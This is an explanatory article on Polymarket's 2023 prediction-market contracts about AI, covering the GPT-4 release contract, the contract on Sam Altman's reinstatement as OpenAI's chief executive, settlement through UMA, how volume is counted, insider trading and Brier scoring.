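# Polymarket's first AI markets in 2023: GPT-4 and the OpenAI board crisis

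## How a Polymarket contract worked in 2023

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price roughly reflects how likely traders think the event is. Polymarket is a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, the type of shared public ledger used by cryptocurrencies. It opened around June 2020, and its customers trade in USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar. In 2023 it listed early contracts on artificial intelligence, including one on the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and one on Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive.

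Some blockchain markets let any user open a contract on any subject, as Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) explain in their survey *SoK*. On Polymarket, users could suggest a question, but the company decided what to list and wrote the terms.

On 3 January 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives in the US, issued an order settling charges against Blockratize, the New York-based company behind Polymarket. The CFTC (2022) found that Polymarket had offered more than 900 event markets without the required registration. Each contract was a pair of binary options, one for Yes and one for No, and the regulator classed such contracts as swaps, which only a registered exchange may offer. Polymarket had to pay a $1.4 million penalty, which the regulator had reduced because the company cooperated, and wind down every market that broke the rules.

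Molly White wrote in a newsletter that the effect was to shut the platform out of the American market. Polymarket blocked visitors by location, but the block didn't keep out every American. One of two bettors interviewed for Mother Jones' *Meet the Internet Gamblers Who Won Big Betting on the Submarine’s Fate* in June 2023 worked in public relations in New York. The ban still matters for contracts on American AI companies because it turned away many of the people with first-hand knowledge of those companies.

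Polymarket was also a small exchange in 2023. According to *Polymarket Does More Volume in 5 Days than All of 2023* (Squiffs, 2024), it handled $73 million of trades that year, compared with $355 million in the first five days of November 2024, around the US presidential election. Dune's *Polymarket's Rise* (2024) put the average number of daily users before May 2024 at under 300 across every contract on the site.

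### One trade, from purchase to payout

Suppose one trader offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share in the same contract. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues use these prices in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* to show how Polymarket matches orders. Because the offers add up to $1, the exchange can pair them. It collects both payments, locks the dollar in a program on the blockchain, and issues a Yes share to the first trader and a No share to the second.

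When the contract settles, whoever holds the winning share exchanges it for the locked dollar. If the answer is Yes, the Yes buyer has turned 60 cents into $1 and the No buyer has lost 40 cents. If the answer is No, the No buyer gains 60 cents and the Yes buyer loses the same amount. Polymarket takes neither side of the bet, and since every pair of shares has a dollar behind it, the money for the winner is always there. (Fees complicate this a little. At the time of the 2022 order the site charged 2% on each transaction, according to Baker McKenzie's *US CFTC Issues $1.4 Million Fine Against Crypto Betting Service Polymarket* (2022), and passed the money to the people who supplied funds for others to trade against.)

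Traders can sell their shares before settlement. The Yes buyer can sell the share to a third person at the current market price, which doesn't create a new pair. If a Yes holder and a No holder sell at the same time, at prices that add up to $1, the exchange destroys the pair and splits the locked dollar between them. The exchange often did this in a June 2023 contract on the Titan, a tourist submersible that had vanished on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic. The trading record at Struct's *Will the missing submarine be found by June 23* lists a sale of 181.27 Yes shares at 99 cents next to a sale of 181.27 No shares at 1 cent.

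### Why the price reads as a probability, and when it misleads

A Yes share is worth $1 multiplied by the chance of a Yes. Someone who puts that chance at 70% values the share at 70 cents and expects to gain, on average, by buying it at 60. Someone who puts the chance at 50% values a No share at 50 cents and expects to gain by buying one at 40. Each purchase pushes the price towards the buyer's estimate, and the price stops moving when the money on the two sides balances. A full-time bettor told Mother Jones that in the Titan contract, Yes was probably the right purchase when its price was 10 cents, and No was when the Yes price was 20 cents, which implies that he put the chance of a Yes somewhere between 10% and 20%.

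Rahman and colleagues call the price a "proxy" for the probability, which is a suitably loose term. A share has two prices at any moment: the most anyone will pay and the least anyone will accept. In a busy contract they are about a cent apart. In a contract with a few dozen traders, the best offer to buy might be 40 cents and the best offer to sell 70. The site might then display the midpoint, 55 cents, or the price of the last sale, which could be hours old. Neither is anyone's considered estimate of the probability. One person with a few hundred dollars can also move such a price a long way, and there may be no better-informed trader to move it back. Prices can be unreliable even with thousands of users. Saguillo and colleagues studied the much larger Polymarket of April 2024 to April 2025 and estimated that traders extracted $40 million by exploiting inconsistent prices.

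Delay also distorts prices, because money in a contract stays locked until settlement unless the trader finds a buyer. If everyone agrees that an event will not happen, and No costs 95 cents with a year left, a buyer of No makes 5 cents after twelve months, a return of about 5.3%. Hardly anyone will buy No for that return if a savings account pays 5%. The Yes price can therefore stay at 5 cents for months even though no trader thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening. The effect shrinks as settlement approaches and is negligible for a contract that settles within a week.

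### Four ways to count one trade

News reports usually judge a market's importance by its volume, the total value of its trades. In the 60-and-40-cent trade, the Yes buyer paid $0.60 and the No buyer paid $0.40, for a total of $1, and the trade created one Yes share and one No share. An analyst could record any of these amounts as the trade's volume.

| What the analyst counts | New pair: Yes at 60¢ meets No at 40¢ | Resale of one Yes share at 60¢ | Titan sale: Yes at 99¢ beside No at 1¢ |
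|---|---|---|---|
| Cash on one side | $0.60 | $0.60 | $179 |
| Cash on the other side | $0.40 | $0.60 | $1.81 |
| Both sides added | $1.00 | $1.20 | $181 |
| Shares | 1 | 1 | 181.27 |

Slivkoff (2025) argues in *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* that it is an error to measure volume by adding both sides of each trade. The blockchain records every match twice, once for the "maker", whose order was already waiting, and once for the "taker", whose order triggered the trade. Most public dashboards had summed all the entries, so a simple sale of Yes shares for $4.13 was counted as $8.26. Slivkoff accepts either side's cash, or the number of shares, as a fair measure. Over days or months, the makers' cash and the takers' cash across the whole platform are about equal, so each is roughly half of the inflated sum.

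Slivkoff works for Paradigm, an investment firm with a stake in Polymarket's rival Kalshi, but the arithmetic is easy to check, and several data providers have started correcting their charts. In a December 2025 post that MEXC reproduced, a data analyst affiliated with Polymarket objected that the company's own site does not double-count. It shows "notional taker volume", which counts each share at $1, on one side of the trade. The analyst added that the main dashboards covering both Polymarket and Kalshi also show notional volume. The site may have counted differently in 2023.

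The choice of counting method matters more for a small contract than these platform-wide averages suggest. A small contract may have too few trades for makers and takers to even out, and when the price is far from 50 cents, counting shares gives a much larger number than counting the cash spent on the cheaper side. At 5 cents, $50 buys 1,000 shares of Yes. For the Titan contract, Mother Jones reported bets of over $300,000, while Struct lists a volume of $2 million from 807 traders. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the magazine went to press while trading continued, and part may well be due to method. The $73 million figure for 2023 is also uncertain, because Squiffs gives no method. If the figure adds both sides, the comparable one-sided total is nearer $37 million.

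### How a contract settled

Polymarket left the final decision on a contract's outcome to UMA, an outside system that pays people to report facts to a blockchain and penalises them for false reports. OpenZeppelin (2023), a security firm that reviewed some of UMA's code that January, described UMA's system of bonds and challenges. A Polymarket contract went through the following steps.

1. Polymarket published the resolution criteria with the contract: what would count as Yes, by what deadline, and which sources would decide.
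2. When the event had happened or the deadline had passed, someone proposed an answer to UMA and put down a bond, a deposit that a wrong answer would forfeit.
3. A short challenge period began. If nobody objected, the answer stood and the holders of winning shares collected their dollars.
4. Anyone who did object had to put down a bond as well.
5. If the dispute persisted, holders of UMA's own token voted on the answer. The loser of the dispute gave up the bond, and part of it went to the winner.

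Polymarket now typically sets the bond at $750 and allows about two hours for a challenge. A first challenge only reopens the question for a second proposal. If that proposal is also challenged, a day or two of debate follows, and then a vote of about 48 hours. The 2023 figures may have differed. Since August 2025, only users on an approved list have been able to propose answers, as Polymarket Guide's *Securing the Oracle* explains.

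Most contracts never reach a vote, and the design relies on that. Anyone who successfully disputes a false proposal can take the proposer's bond, which discourages false proposals. The weak point is the vote, which is weighted by the tokens behind each answer and can take some of the stake of voters who end up in the minority. Rahman and colleagues point out that a rational voter in such a system backs the answer that others will back. They note that this is usually the true answer, because the truth is the easiest to agree on, but it may not be when the wording is unclear or a large holder favors another answer. In 2025 five accounts held 45.6% of the voting power. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a community handbook, says that a small group of UMA regulars had a disproportionate influence on how contracts were interpreted before July 2025, a period that includes all of the 2023 contracts.

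The Titan contract was hard to settle. It would resolve to Yes if the vessel was "found" by the end of 23 June 2023. Nobody had to recover it, but finding pieces without the passenger cabin would not count. Yes traded near 10 cents until the US Coast Guard confirmed debris on the sea floor, after which traders favored Yes. UMA then had to decide whether the debris amounted to the vessel. The last trades on Struct's record have Yes at 99 cents, so by then traders had little doubt that UMA would rule for Yes. A year later, *Polymarket Says It's 'Conclusive' Barron Trump Was Involved in $DJT* (2024) still listed the dispute among the controversies that had strained Polymarket's relationship with UMA.

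A Polymarket price is strictly the chance that a contract will settle as Yes under its written terms. This is usually the same as the chance of the event, but the two can differ when the terms depend on the meaning of a word like "found", or "released" for a software product.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for comparing odds with outcomes is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A price of 60 cents scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the answer is Yes and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it is No. Lower scores are better, and the baseline is 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

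Squaring the error rewards forecasters for giving the probability they believe. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For events that happen 60% of the time, a forecaster who always says 60% averages 0.24, and one who always says 90% averages 0.33. But someone who knows nothing and always says 50% averages 0.25, so it takes many contracts to tell skill from luck on questions of this kind. A contract's score also depends on when the analyst reads the price. Against a Yes settlement, the Titan contract scores 0.81 at 10 cents and 0.0001 at 99 cents, and the price differed only because the debris had been discovered.

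## Contracts on GPT-4 and other AI products

In early 2023, many people who followed AI expected OpenAI to release a new language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and answer questions. The company had released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and, in November 2022, the chatbot ChatGPT, which ran on an improved model called GPT-3.5. Polymarket listed a contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-4 by the end of 31 May 2023. Struct puts the contract's volume at $118,000, from 300 trades among 56 traders. This was an average of about $2,100 per trader and well under 1% of the site's trading that year.

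### What counted as GPT-4

The contract would settle as Yes if OpenAI made GPT-4 generally available to the public by the deadline. A beta or test version counted if the public could use it, but a closed beta did not. The product had to be named GPT-4 or be the same kind of advance over GPT-3 that GPT-3 had been over GPT-2. A model branded as GPT-3.5 or as a version of GPT-3 would not count, however good it was. OpenAI's website was the main source for the decision, with a consensus of credible reporting as the fallback.

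Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, came close to testing this wording in February 2023, when it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. People speculated that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed this on 14 March. If this had come out in February, a Yes holder could have claimed that GPT-4 was already in public use. The claim would have been weak under the terms, because Microsoft had released the product, not OpenAI, it did not carry the GPT-4 name, and Microsoft was admitting users from a waiting list. The question stopped mattering when OpenAI released GPT-4 itself before the deadline, but it could have decided who got paid in a contract that ended in February.

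OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March, 78 days before the deadline. Subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plan could use it that day, while developers who wanted to build on it had to join a waitlist. A waitlist alone might have led to a dispute, since it falls between a public release and a closed beta. The subscription was much harder to dispute, because members of the public could sign up and use the model, and the terms did not require it to be free. Polymarket's later contracts on GPT-5 expressly accept an "open rolling waitlist", which removes the ambiguity.

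### What the GPT-4 prices can show

The last 25 entries in Struct's trading record are all at 98 or 99 cents for Yes, or 1 cent for No. Struct lists them only as three years old, but they probably date from after the launch, since those prices fit a contract whose answer is already known. Struct does not state how the contract settled, but the prices and the close match between its terms and the launch suggest that it settled as Yes. No report of a dispute has surfaced.

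A few people were still buying No at this stage. One account sold about 8,100 No shares at 1 cent each, and two others bought 6,000 of them for $60. Those 6,000 shares would have paid $6,000 if UMA had ruled for No. Buying them also made sense for anyone who held Yes shares and wanted to redeem Yes and No shares in pairs before settlement.

The 25 entries total roughly $5,200, a small part of the contract's volume. Struct gives no opening date or earlier prices, so the entries don't show whether Polymarket's traders expected the launch.

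The closest substitute is Manifold, a site where users bet play money on questions they write themselves. In late 2022 its users expected GPT-4 to be released soon, but they became less confident in the new year. The price rose sharply in February, when Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot. A separate Manifold question on whether Bing was running GPT-4, which it was, stayed at around 50–60%. On 9 March Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said at an event that GPT-4 was about to be released, and the price of the release question jumped again. GPT-4 launched five days later.

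Polymarket's traders could read the same news and may have reacted the same way, but the two sites had different users. Manifold was open to Americans, including people who knew OpenAI's plans or said they did. At two social events, a Manifold employee met people who claimed to be trading on inside information about GPT-4. One had reportedly bet everything on a release by a certain date and lost when the launch was delayed. These traders used anonymous accounts, so nobody could check whether they had placed the large Yes bets in February.

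### ChatGPT, TIME and Google

The contract on whether ChatGPT would stay free through 30 April 2023 was much smaller. Struct lists a volume of $15,000 from 125 trades among 43 traders. The contract would settle as Yes if some version of ChatGPT remained free for indefinite use, even if OpenAI turned free users away when demand was high. Charging users after ten free exchanges or beyond a weekly cap would have made the answer No. OpenAI kept a free version, so the contract should have settled as Yes, though Struct does not state the result. The last recorded prices for Yes range from 90 to 98 cents.

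Much of that range did not reflect changes of opinion. One account repeatedly bought Yes at 91 or 92 cents and sold it at 95 or 96, earning the difference from people who wanted to trade immediately, so the implied probability moved by about four points depending on whether the latest of them was selling or buying. Late in the contract, another account spent $3,340 on Yes at an average of 97.8 cents. The purchase made up more than a fifth of the contract's lifetime volume and could earn at most about $77. Three of the 15 accounts in these entries are also among the ten in the GPT-4 record, so the two contracts shared some traders.

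A contract on whether AI would be TIME magazine's Person of the Year for 2023 attracted 111 traders and $39,000, according to Struct, which was more traders but less money than the GPT-4 contract. To settle as Yes, the contract required TIME to name AI itself or something like ChatGPT or GPT-4. "AI and Sam Altman" would also have counted, but "OpenAI Team" would not. TIME chose Taylor Swift. Orrery's *Will AI be the 2023 TIME Person of the Year?*, a page built on Polymarket's data, lists the settlement as No and the volume as $40,700.

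The last trades in this contract show how little money could move a price. Yes had been trading at around 25 to 27 cents when one account ordered 200 No shares for $180. The order used up the remaining offer to buy Yes at 24 cents, and the next offers were at 2 cents, so the price fell 22 points. In the next recorded trade, somebody paid 31 cents for Yes. After that it sold for a tenth of a cent. The order book was almost empty, so a chart of these trades would misleadingly suggest a collapse, a recovery and another collapse.

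The smallest of these contracts, at $4,000, was on whether Google would have the best language model before 2024. Under the terms given in Accrue's *Will Google have the best LLM before 2024?*, "best" meant first place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers from two unnamed models and the votes are converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Only a model open to the public by 31 December could count. If Google released one too late in the year to be ranked, Polymarket could wait until 1 February 2024 and then, if necessary, have the rating calculated with the leaderboard's own code. Google released Gemini Pro that December, but it ranked below OpenAI's GPT-4, so the answer under the terms was No. Accrue does not report how the contract settled.

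No Polymarket contract on AI from before 2023 has been found. One may still exist, since the CFTC counted more than 900 event markets on the site by January 2022.

### The number nobody published

In one contract, traders bet on whether GPT-4 would have at least 500 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that are set during training. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI kept GPT-4's count secret and left it out of the model's technical report. Unconfirmed press reports put it at a trillion or more. The contract was to settle on a consensus of credible reporting, and it was hard to say whether these reports were enough.

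Orrery's *Will GPT-4 have 500b+ parameters?* shows a price of 50 cents. This could mean the contract settled in an even split, a rare outcome in which Yes and No shares each pay 50 cents, or it could be the midpoint a website might display when nobody is offering to trade. Orrery's page for the TIME contract shows its settled value of zero even though that contract has no offers left, so an even split is likely but not confirmed. In an even split, anyone who had paid 70 cents for Yes would have lost 20 cents a share, even if GPT-4 was far above the threshold.

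Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit predictions rather than buy shares, had a similar problem with its 2020 question *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)*. The median forecast from 110 people was 3,596 billion, and the lower quartile was 1,445 billion, so the combined forecast gave well over a 75% chance that the model would exceed 500 billion. Metaculus ruled the question "ambiguous" in a decision dated 1 January 2023, ten weeks before GPT-4 came out. Unless the site backdated the decision, OpenAI's later silence about the parameter count cannot have been the reason for it.

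### From $118,000 to millions

On 30 December 2023, Polymarket opened another OpenAI contract, on whether the company would announce in 2024 that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person. PolyCoach's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* records a volume of $907,000 and a settlement of No on 31 December 2024. The most successful account made $47,000 betting on No, and the least successful lost $31,000 betting on Yes. Another trader held No for 334 days and made about $5,000 on $124,000 of trades, or 4%. Returns this low can keep Yes prices too high in long contracts. In December 2025, The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% on Polymarket and Kalshi that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026.

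Contracts on new OpenAI models also grew, though not steadily. Struct's figures allow a comparison on one site's count.

| Model and deadline | Volume | Traders | Volume per trader | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 by 31 May 2023 | $118,000 | 56 | $2,100 | 14 March 2023 |
| GPT-4.5 by 31 March 2024 | $23,000 | 61 | $380 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5 by 31 December 2024 | $733,000 | 2,783 | $260 | August 2025 |
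| GPT-5 by 10 August 2025 | $3 million | 1,481 | $2,000 | August 2025 |

The terms for GPT-4.5, as Struct reproduces them, are nearly identical to those for GPT-4, and the contract was just as obscure. Struct counts 50 times as many traders in the 2024 contract on GPT-5 as in the GPT-4 contract, most of them betting small amounts. The August 2025 contract listed on Struct had fewer traders than the 2024 one but four times as much money bet, and its last recorded trades were at 99.8 or 99.9 cents for Yes. By December 2025, bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information.

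Polymarket also began to offer several deadlines for the same model. In August 2026, Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* had Yes at 11 cents for a release by the end of that month and 84 cents for one by the end of the year. The difference implies a 73% chance of a release between September and December. The single GPT-4 contract could not provide such an estimate because its price covered every date up to the deadline.

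Similar contracts followed the small Google one. Mousterou (2025) described one on which company would have the top model on 31 January 2025, again according to Chatbot Arena, with ties broken by alphabetical order. Google's Gemini stood at 83% and ChatGPT at 13%. Struct lists two contracts of this type for the end of June 2026, with volumes of $1.79 million for Anthropic and $942,000 for Google.

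### Insiders

Release dates are unusually easy to bet on with inside knowledge because the company alone decides them and many employees may know them days ahead. In 2023, an insider would have found few people on Polymarket to bet against, and a large order would have moved the price before the insider could make much money. This was less of a problem in the bigger contracts.

In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information calculated that four of the accounts had made over $13,000 between them. The timing raised suspicions that the owners worked at OpenAI or knew someone who did, but it wasn't proof, since rumors about a launch often circulate in public and some people who bet on them will be right.

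Firmer evidence that OpenAI staff used such markets came two months later. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades, so there is no known link to GPT-5.2. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket* adds, from the same Wired story, that Unusual Whales, which tracks trading data, had flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, based on its own judgment of what looks suspicious.

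The one known criminal case against an employee of a big AI company involved bets on search trends, not a model release. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million from these bets on Polymarket. That September, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges. He says he was just gambling (Slashdot, 2026).

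The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in a memorandum for public companies that some platform operators have suggested informed trading makes prices more accurate. The Manifold employee took a similar view of the people who said they had inside information on GPT-4. This argument has some merit if the only aim is a good forecast. But insiders profit at the expense of other traders, who may stop trading if they expect to lose to someone who already knows the answer. The insider's employer also loses control of its secrets.

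Regulators have sided with the employers. On 25 February 2026 the CFTC said that it could police illegal trading on any prediction market, including trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. Polymarket changed its own rules on 23 March. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) lists bans on using stolen confidential information, acting on illegal tips, and betting by anyone in a position to influence the outcome. The last ban would clearly cover an OpenAI manager who sets a launch date. The rules apply to both Polymarket's offshore site, which handled most of its trading, and its new US exchange.

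Enforcement depends on knowing who is behind an account. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reported in August that the company had begun passing suspects to prosecutors. The CFTC has since finalised a rule that will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. The rule moves event contracts to the futures reporting system from 29 January 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026).

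## The contract on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. By that Sunday, Polymarket had listed a contract on whether he would return as chief executive before the end of the year. It became the busiest of the site's known AI contracts from 2023. Struct counts 1,710 trades among 225 traders and $367,000 in volume, about three times the volume of the GPT-4 contract.

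The contract would settle as Yes if Altman "resumes his role as CEO of OpenAI" by 11:59 pm Eastern time on 31 December. Official statements from OpenAI and Altman, along with a consensus of credible reporting, would determine the outcome. The terms did not say whether an announced return was enough or whether Altman had to be back at work, and this ambiguity mattered for about a week.

### The first weekend

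The board fired Altman on a video call at around noon in San Francisco. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no example. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, heard a minute before the public did, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its chairman, and he quit that evening. Three senior researchers resigned too, according to Synthedia's *Timeline of the 106-Hour OpenAI Saga, Altman Will Return, New Board Formed* (2023).

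On Saturday the chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance. By then investors were pressing the board to reverse it, and The Information reported that Altman was discussing a return, which would require the board members to leave. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) collected the day's other reports. According to The Verge, the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and reinstate Altman, then wavered and let a 5 pm deadline pass. That night the chief strategy officer told staff that OpenAI was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back.

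Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and the talks failed that evening. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted Altman out, told staff that Altman would not return.

The earliest reported Polymarket price dates from after this appointment. CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* put Yes at 10 cents and said the odds had "flipped" on Sunday, when Bloomberg reported that Shear had the job. Yes had therefore probably been above 50 cents earlier in the day, but how far above is unknown.

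Other markets give a rough idea of how expectations changed over the weekend. On Saturday the blog beza1e1 summarised other prediction markets' odds of a return within a year as "probably not". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes a play-money market on Manifold whose chart shows the firing, the first plan to reinstate Altman, its collapse, and the second plan, which worked. Worldcoin, the cryptocurrency of another company Altman founded, moved in much the same way. Weiss's *Worldcoin's price seesaws* (2023) reports that it fell from $2.04 to $1.84 after the firing, climbed to $2.54 on Sunday during the talks and was back at $2.29 on Monday morning.

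Worldcoin's price is a poor guide to the odds of Altman's return, though. Other AI-themed tokens also rallied that weekend, partly on unrelated news about Elon Musk's company xAI. On Monday, when it seemed Altman would never return to OpenAI, Worldcoin still cost more than it had before he was fired.

### From 10 cents to 98

CoinDesk covered the contract in two more articles, *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* and *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023). The three articles give the following prices for Yes, the last of which is inferred from two traders' gains.

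| Time in San Francisco | Yes price | Latest news |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 19 November, just before midnight | 10¢ | The board has chosen Shear over Altman |
| Monday 20 November, around midday (US) | 18¢, the day's low | Microsoft has hired Altman; employees are signing a letter against the board |
| Monday afternoon | 50¢, then 48–53¢ | More employees sign |
| Monday, just before midnight | 55¢ | Bloomberg reports intensive talks |
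| Wednesday 22 November, just after midnight | about 97–98¢ | OpenAI has announced an agreement with Altman |

The fall to 10 cents was probably a reaction to Shear's appointment alone, because the first article doesn't mention Microsoft's job offer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced at around midnight that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group there (CNN, 2023).

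That offer could have moved the price either way. Altman now had a job and less reason to go back, but Nadella had also invited Altman's colleagues, which made it easier for OpenAI's staff to threaten to leave. By Monday morning, 505 of them had signed a letter saying that unless the board resigned, they would quit and could join Microsoft. By evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

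The letter is hard to credit with the recovery, because Yes still sold for 18 cents around midday on Monday, when hundreds of employees had already signed. The price had presumably been higher before that, since CoinDesk calls 18 cents a low. It then nearly tripled in a few hours. The growing number of signatures may have persuaded traders that the threat was serious, or traders may have been slow to react because few people were watching a contract this size. There is no way to tell without the time of each trade.

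The last rise on Monday is easier to match with news reports. Beltran (2023) wrote that OpenAI's venture investors were still fighting for Altman's return because the company might become worthless without him. Bloomberg then reported intensive negotiations, and the price of Yes rose above 50 cents again.

The only reported prices for Tuesday come from Kalshi, a rival exchange that is legal in the US. Kalshi's *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge?* puts the price of Altman's return near 60 cents from Monday evening to Tuesday morning, as high as 88 cents on Tuesday afternoon, and at 76 cents when trading closed, before the announcement. Kalshi says its traders considered the return "a foregone conclusion", but a price of 76 cents implies almost a one-in-four chance that it wouldn't happen.

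The two exchanges' prices are not directly comparable either. Kalshi's contract, *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?*, was on who would be announced as the next permanent chief executive, and its deadline was a year later than Polymarket's. Interim appointments did not count, so bets on Shear would pay out only if he was given the job permanently. Altman's price was somewhat higher on Kalshi, as these terms would suggest. Kalshi's contract was also much smaller, with a volume of $72,692.

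### Who made money

Traders had bet $210,579 on the Polymarket contract by the end of Monday and over $275,000 by the early hours of Wednesday. If Struct's total of $367,000 is measured the same way, about a quarter of the trading came after OpenAI announced the agreement.

One trader held Yes shares worth $44,777 after the announcement, a gain of $14,956. The shares had cost almost $30,000, roughly a tenth of all the money bet by then. The trader had paid 65 cents per share on average, so must have bought some of them, most likely on Tuesday, at prices higher than any CoinDesk reported before the agreement. Another trader had paid 46 cents on average and was up 114%. Neither had bought mainly near the low, when a Yes share returned ten times its price.

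The largest remaining No position belonged to an account named after Sutskever. It was worth $616, having lost 94% of its value, or about $10,000. No was trading at 2 or 3 cents by then, so a 94% loss implies an average purchase price between 33 and 50 cents. The holder had therefore bet against Altman's return when the odds were fairly even, unlike those who felt sure on Sunday night that he would not return, who would have paid around 90 cents.

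### An agreement in principle

OpenAI announced the agreement just after 10 pm on Tuesday in San Francisco, when it was already Wednesday 22 November on the East Coast. Altman would return as chief executive under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Adam D'Angelo, who had sat on the old board.

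More than two hours later, the Polymarket contract was still open because, CoinDesk explained, nobody had yet proposed an answer to UMA. CoinDesk also reminded readers of the argument over whether searchers had "found" the Titan submersible.

Anyone thinking of proposing Yes that night had reason to be cautious. OpenAI had announced an agreement "in principle", and an earlier one had fallen apart on Saturday. Even if this one held, a challenger could have argued that Altman had not yet resumed the role, and the proposer's bond would then have depended on the meaning of "resumes". Traders who left Yes at 97 or 98 cents were allowing for these risks and for the wait until the market resolved.

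OpenAI removed the doubt on Wednesday 29 November, 32 days before the contract's deadline. It published a message to staff in which Altman wrote, "I am returning to OpenAI as CEO." *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) reported the formal reinstatement that day.

The settlement date is unknown, but it could have been 22 November, if somebody proposed Yes soon after CoinDesk's update and nobody objected, or some time after the formal reinstatement. Yes is priced between 97.2 and 99.9 cents in Struct's last 25 entries, which leaves little doubt that the contract settled as Yes. In one of the final trades, an account spent about $5,290 on Yes shares for a possible profit of roughly $5. Most of the matching No shares went to an account that paid $5 for 5,000 of them, which would have returned $5,000 if the contract had settled as No.

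### Were the swings excessive?

CoinDesk's use of "bipolar" in its headline implies that the traders were overreacting. Their Sunday-night price of 10 cents did score badly, with a Brier score of 0.81 against the baseline of 0.25 (lower is better). A price of 55 cents scores about 0.20.

A bad score on one event doesn't make a forecast unreasonable, since things with a 10% chance do happen. The board had just turned down Altman's return after two days of pressure from investors, executives and staff, and had hired someone else. Fortune (2023) wrote that it had become "clear" at that point that OpenAI would not take Altman back. Traders who left a 10% chance of a return were less certain than the magazine. One could object that the weekend's resignations had already shown how much of the company the board might lose, but the scale of the revolt and Sutskever's change of side became known only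 on Monday.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a way to examine the swings without deciding what the right price was. It measures a forecast's movement as the sum of its squared changes. It shows that if a forecaster starts at probability *p*, responds correctly to news and eventually learns the answer, this sum averages *p*(1 − *p*).

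This is because nobody can predict the next change in a sound forecast. If traders knew that the price was likely to rise tomorrow, they would buy today. The changes are therefore uncorrelated, so the sum of their squares equals, on average, the square of the total change from *p* to the outcome. The outcome is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so the average squared total change is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). For a starting price of 10 cents, this is 0.09.

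The Altman contract went from 10 cents to 18, 50, 55 and finally 100. The squares of these changes, measured in dollars, add up to about 0.31, three and a half times the average for a contract starting at 10 cents. This alone doesn't show that traders overreacted, because one that resolves Yes from that price will often move far more than average, however sensible the traders are. Suppose the price had stayed at 10 cents until the answer arrived. The total would be 0.81 if Altman returned and 0.01 if he didn't. With a one-in-ten chance of his return, the average is 0.09.

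Rational traders could produce this series of prices if, at each step, the news either raised the price to the next level or ended Altman's chances and sent it to zero. The current price would be fair if the chance of a rise equaled the current price divided by the next one.

| Step | Squared change | Chance of good news |
|---|---|---|
| 10¢ to 18¢ | 0.0064 | 56% |
| 18¢ to 50¢ | 0.1024 | 36% |
| 50¢ to 55¢ | 0.0025 | 91% |
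| 55¢ to 100¢ | 0.2025 | 55% |
| All four | 0.3138 | 10% |

The four chances multiply to 10%, so one crisis in ten would follow this path, and Altman would return each time. The other nine would average about 0.065, which brings the overall average to 0.09. Someone who saw only a crisis that took this path would think the market was unstable.

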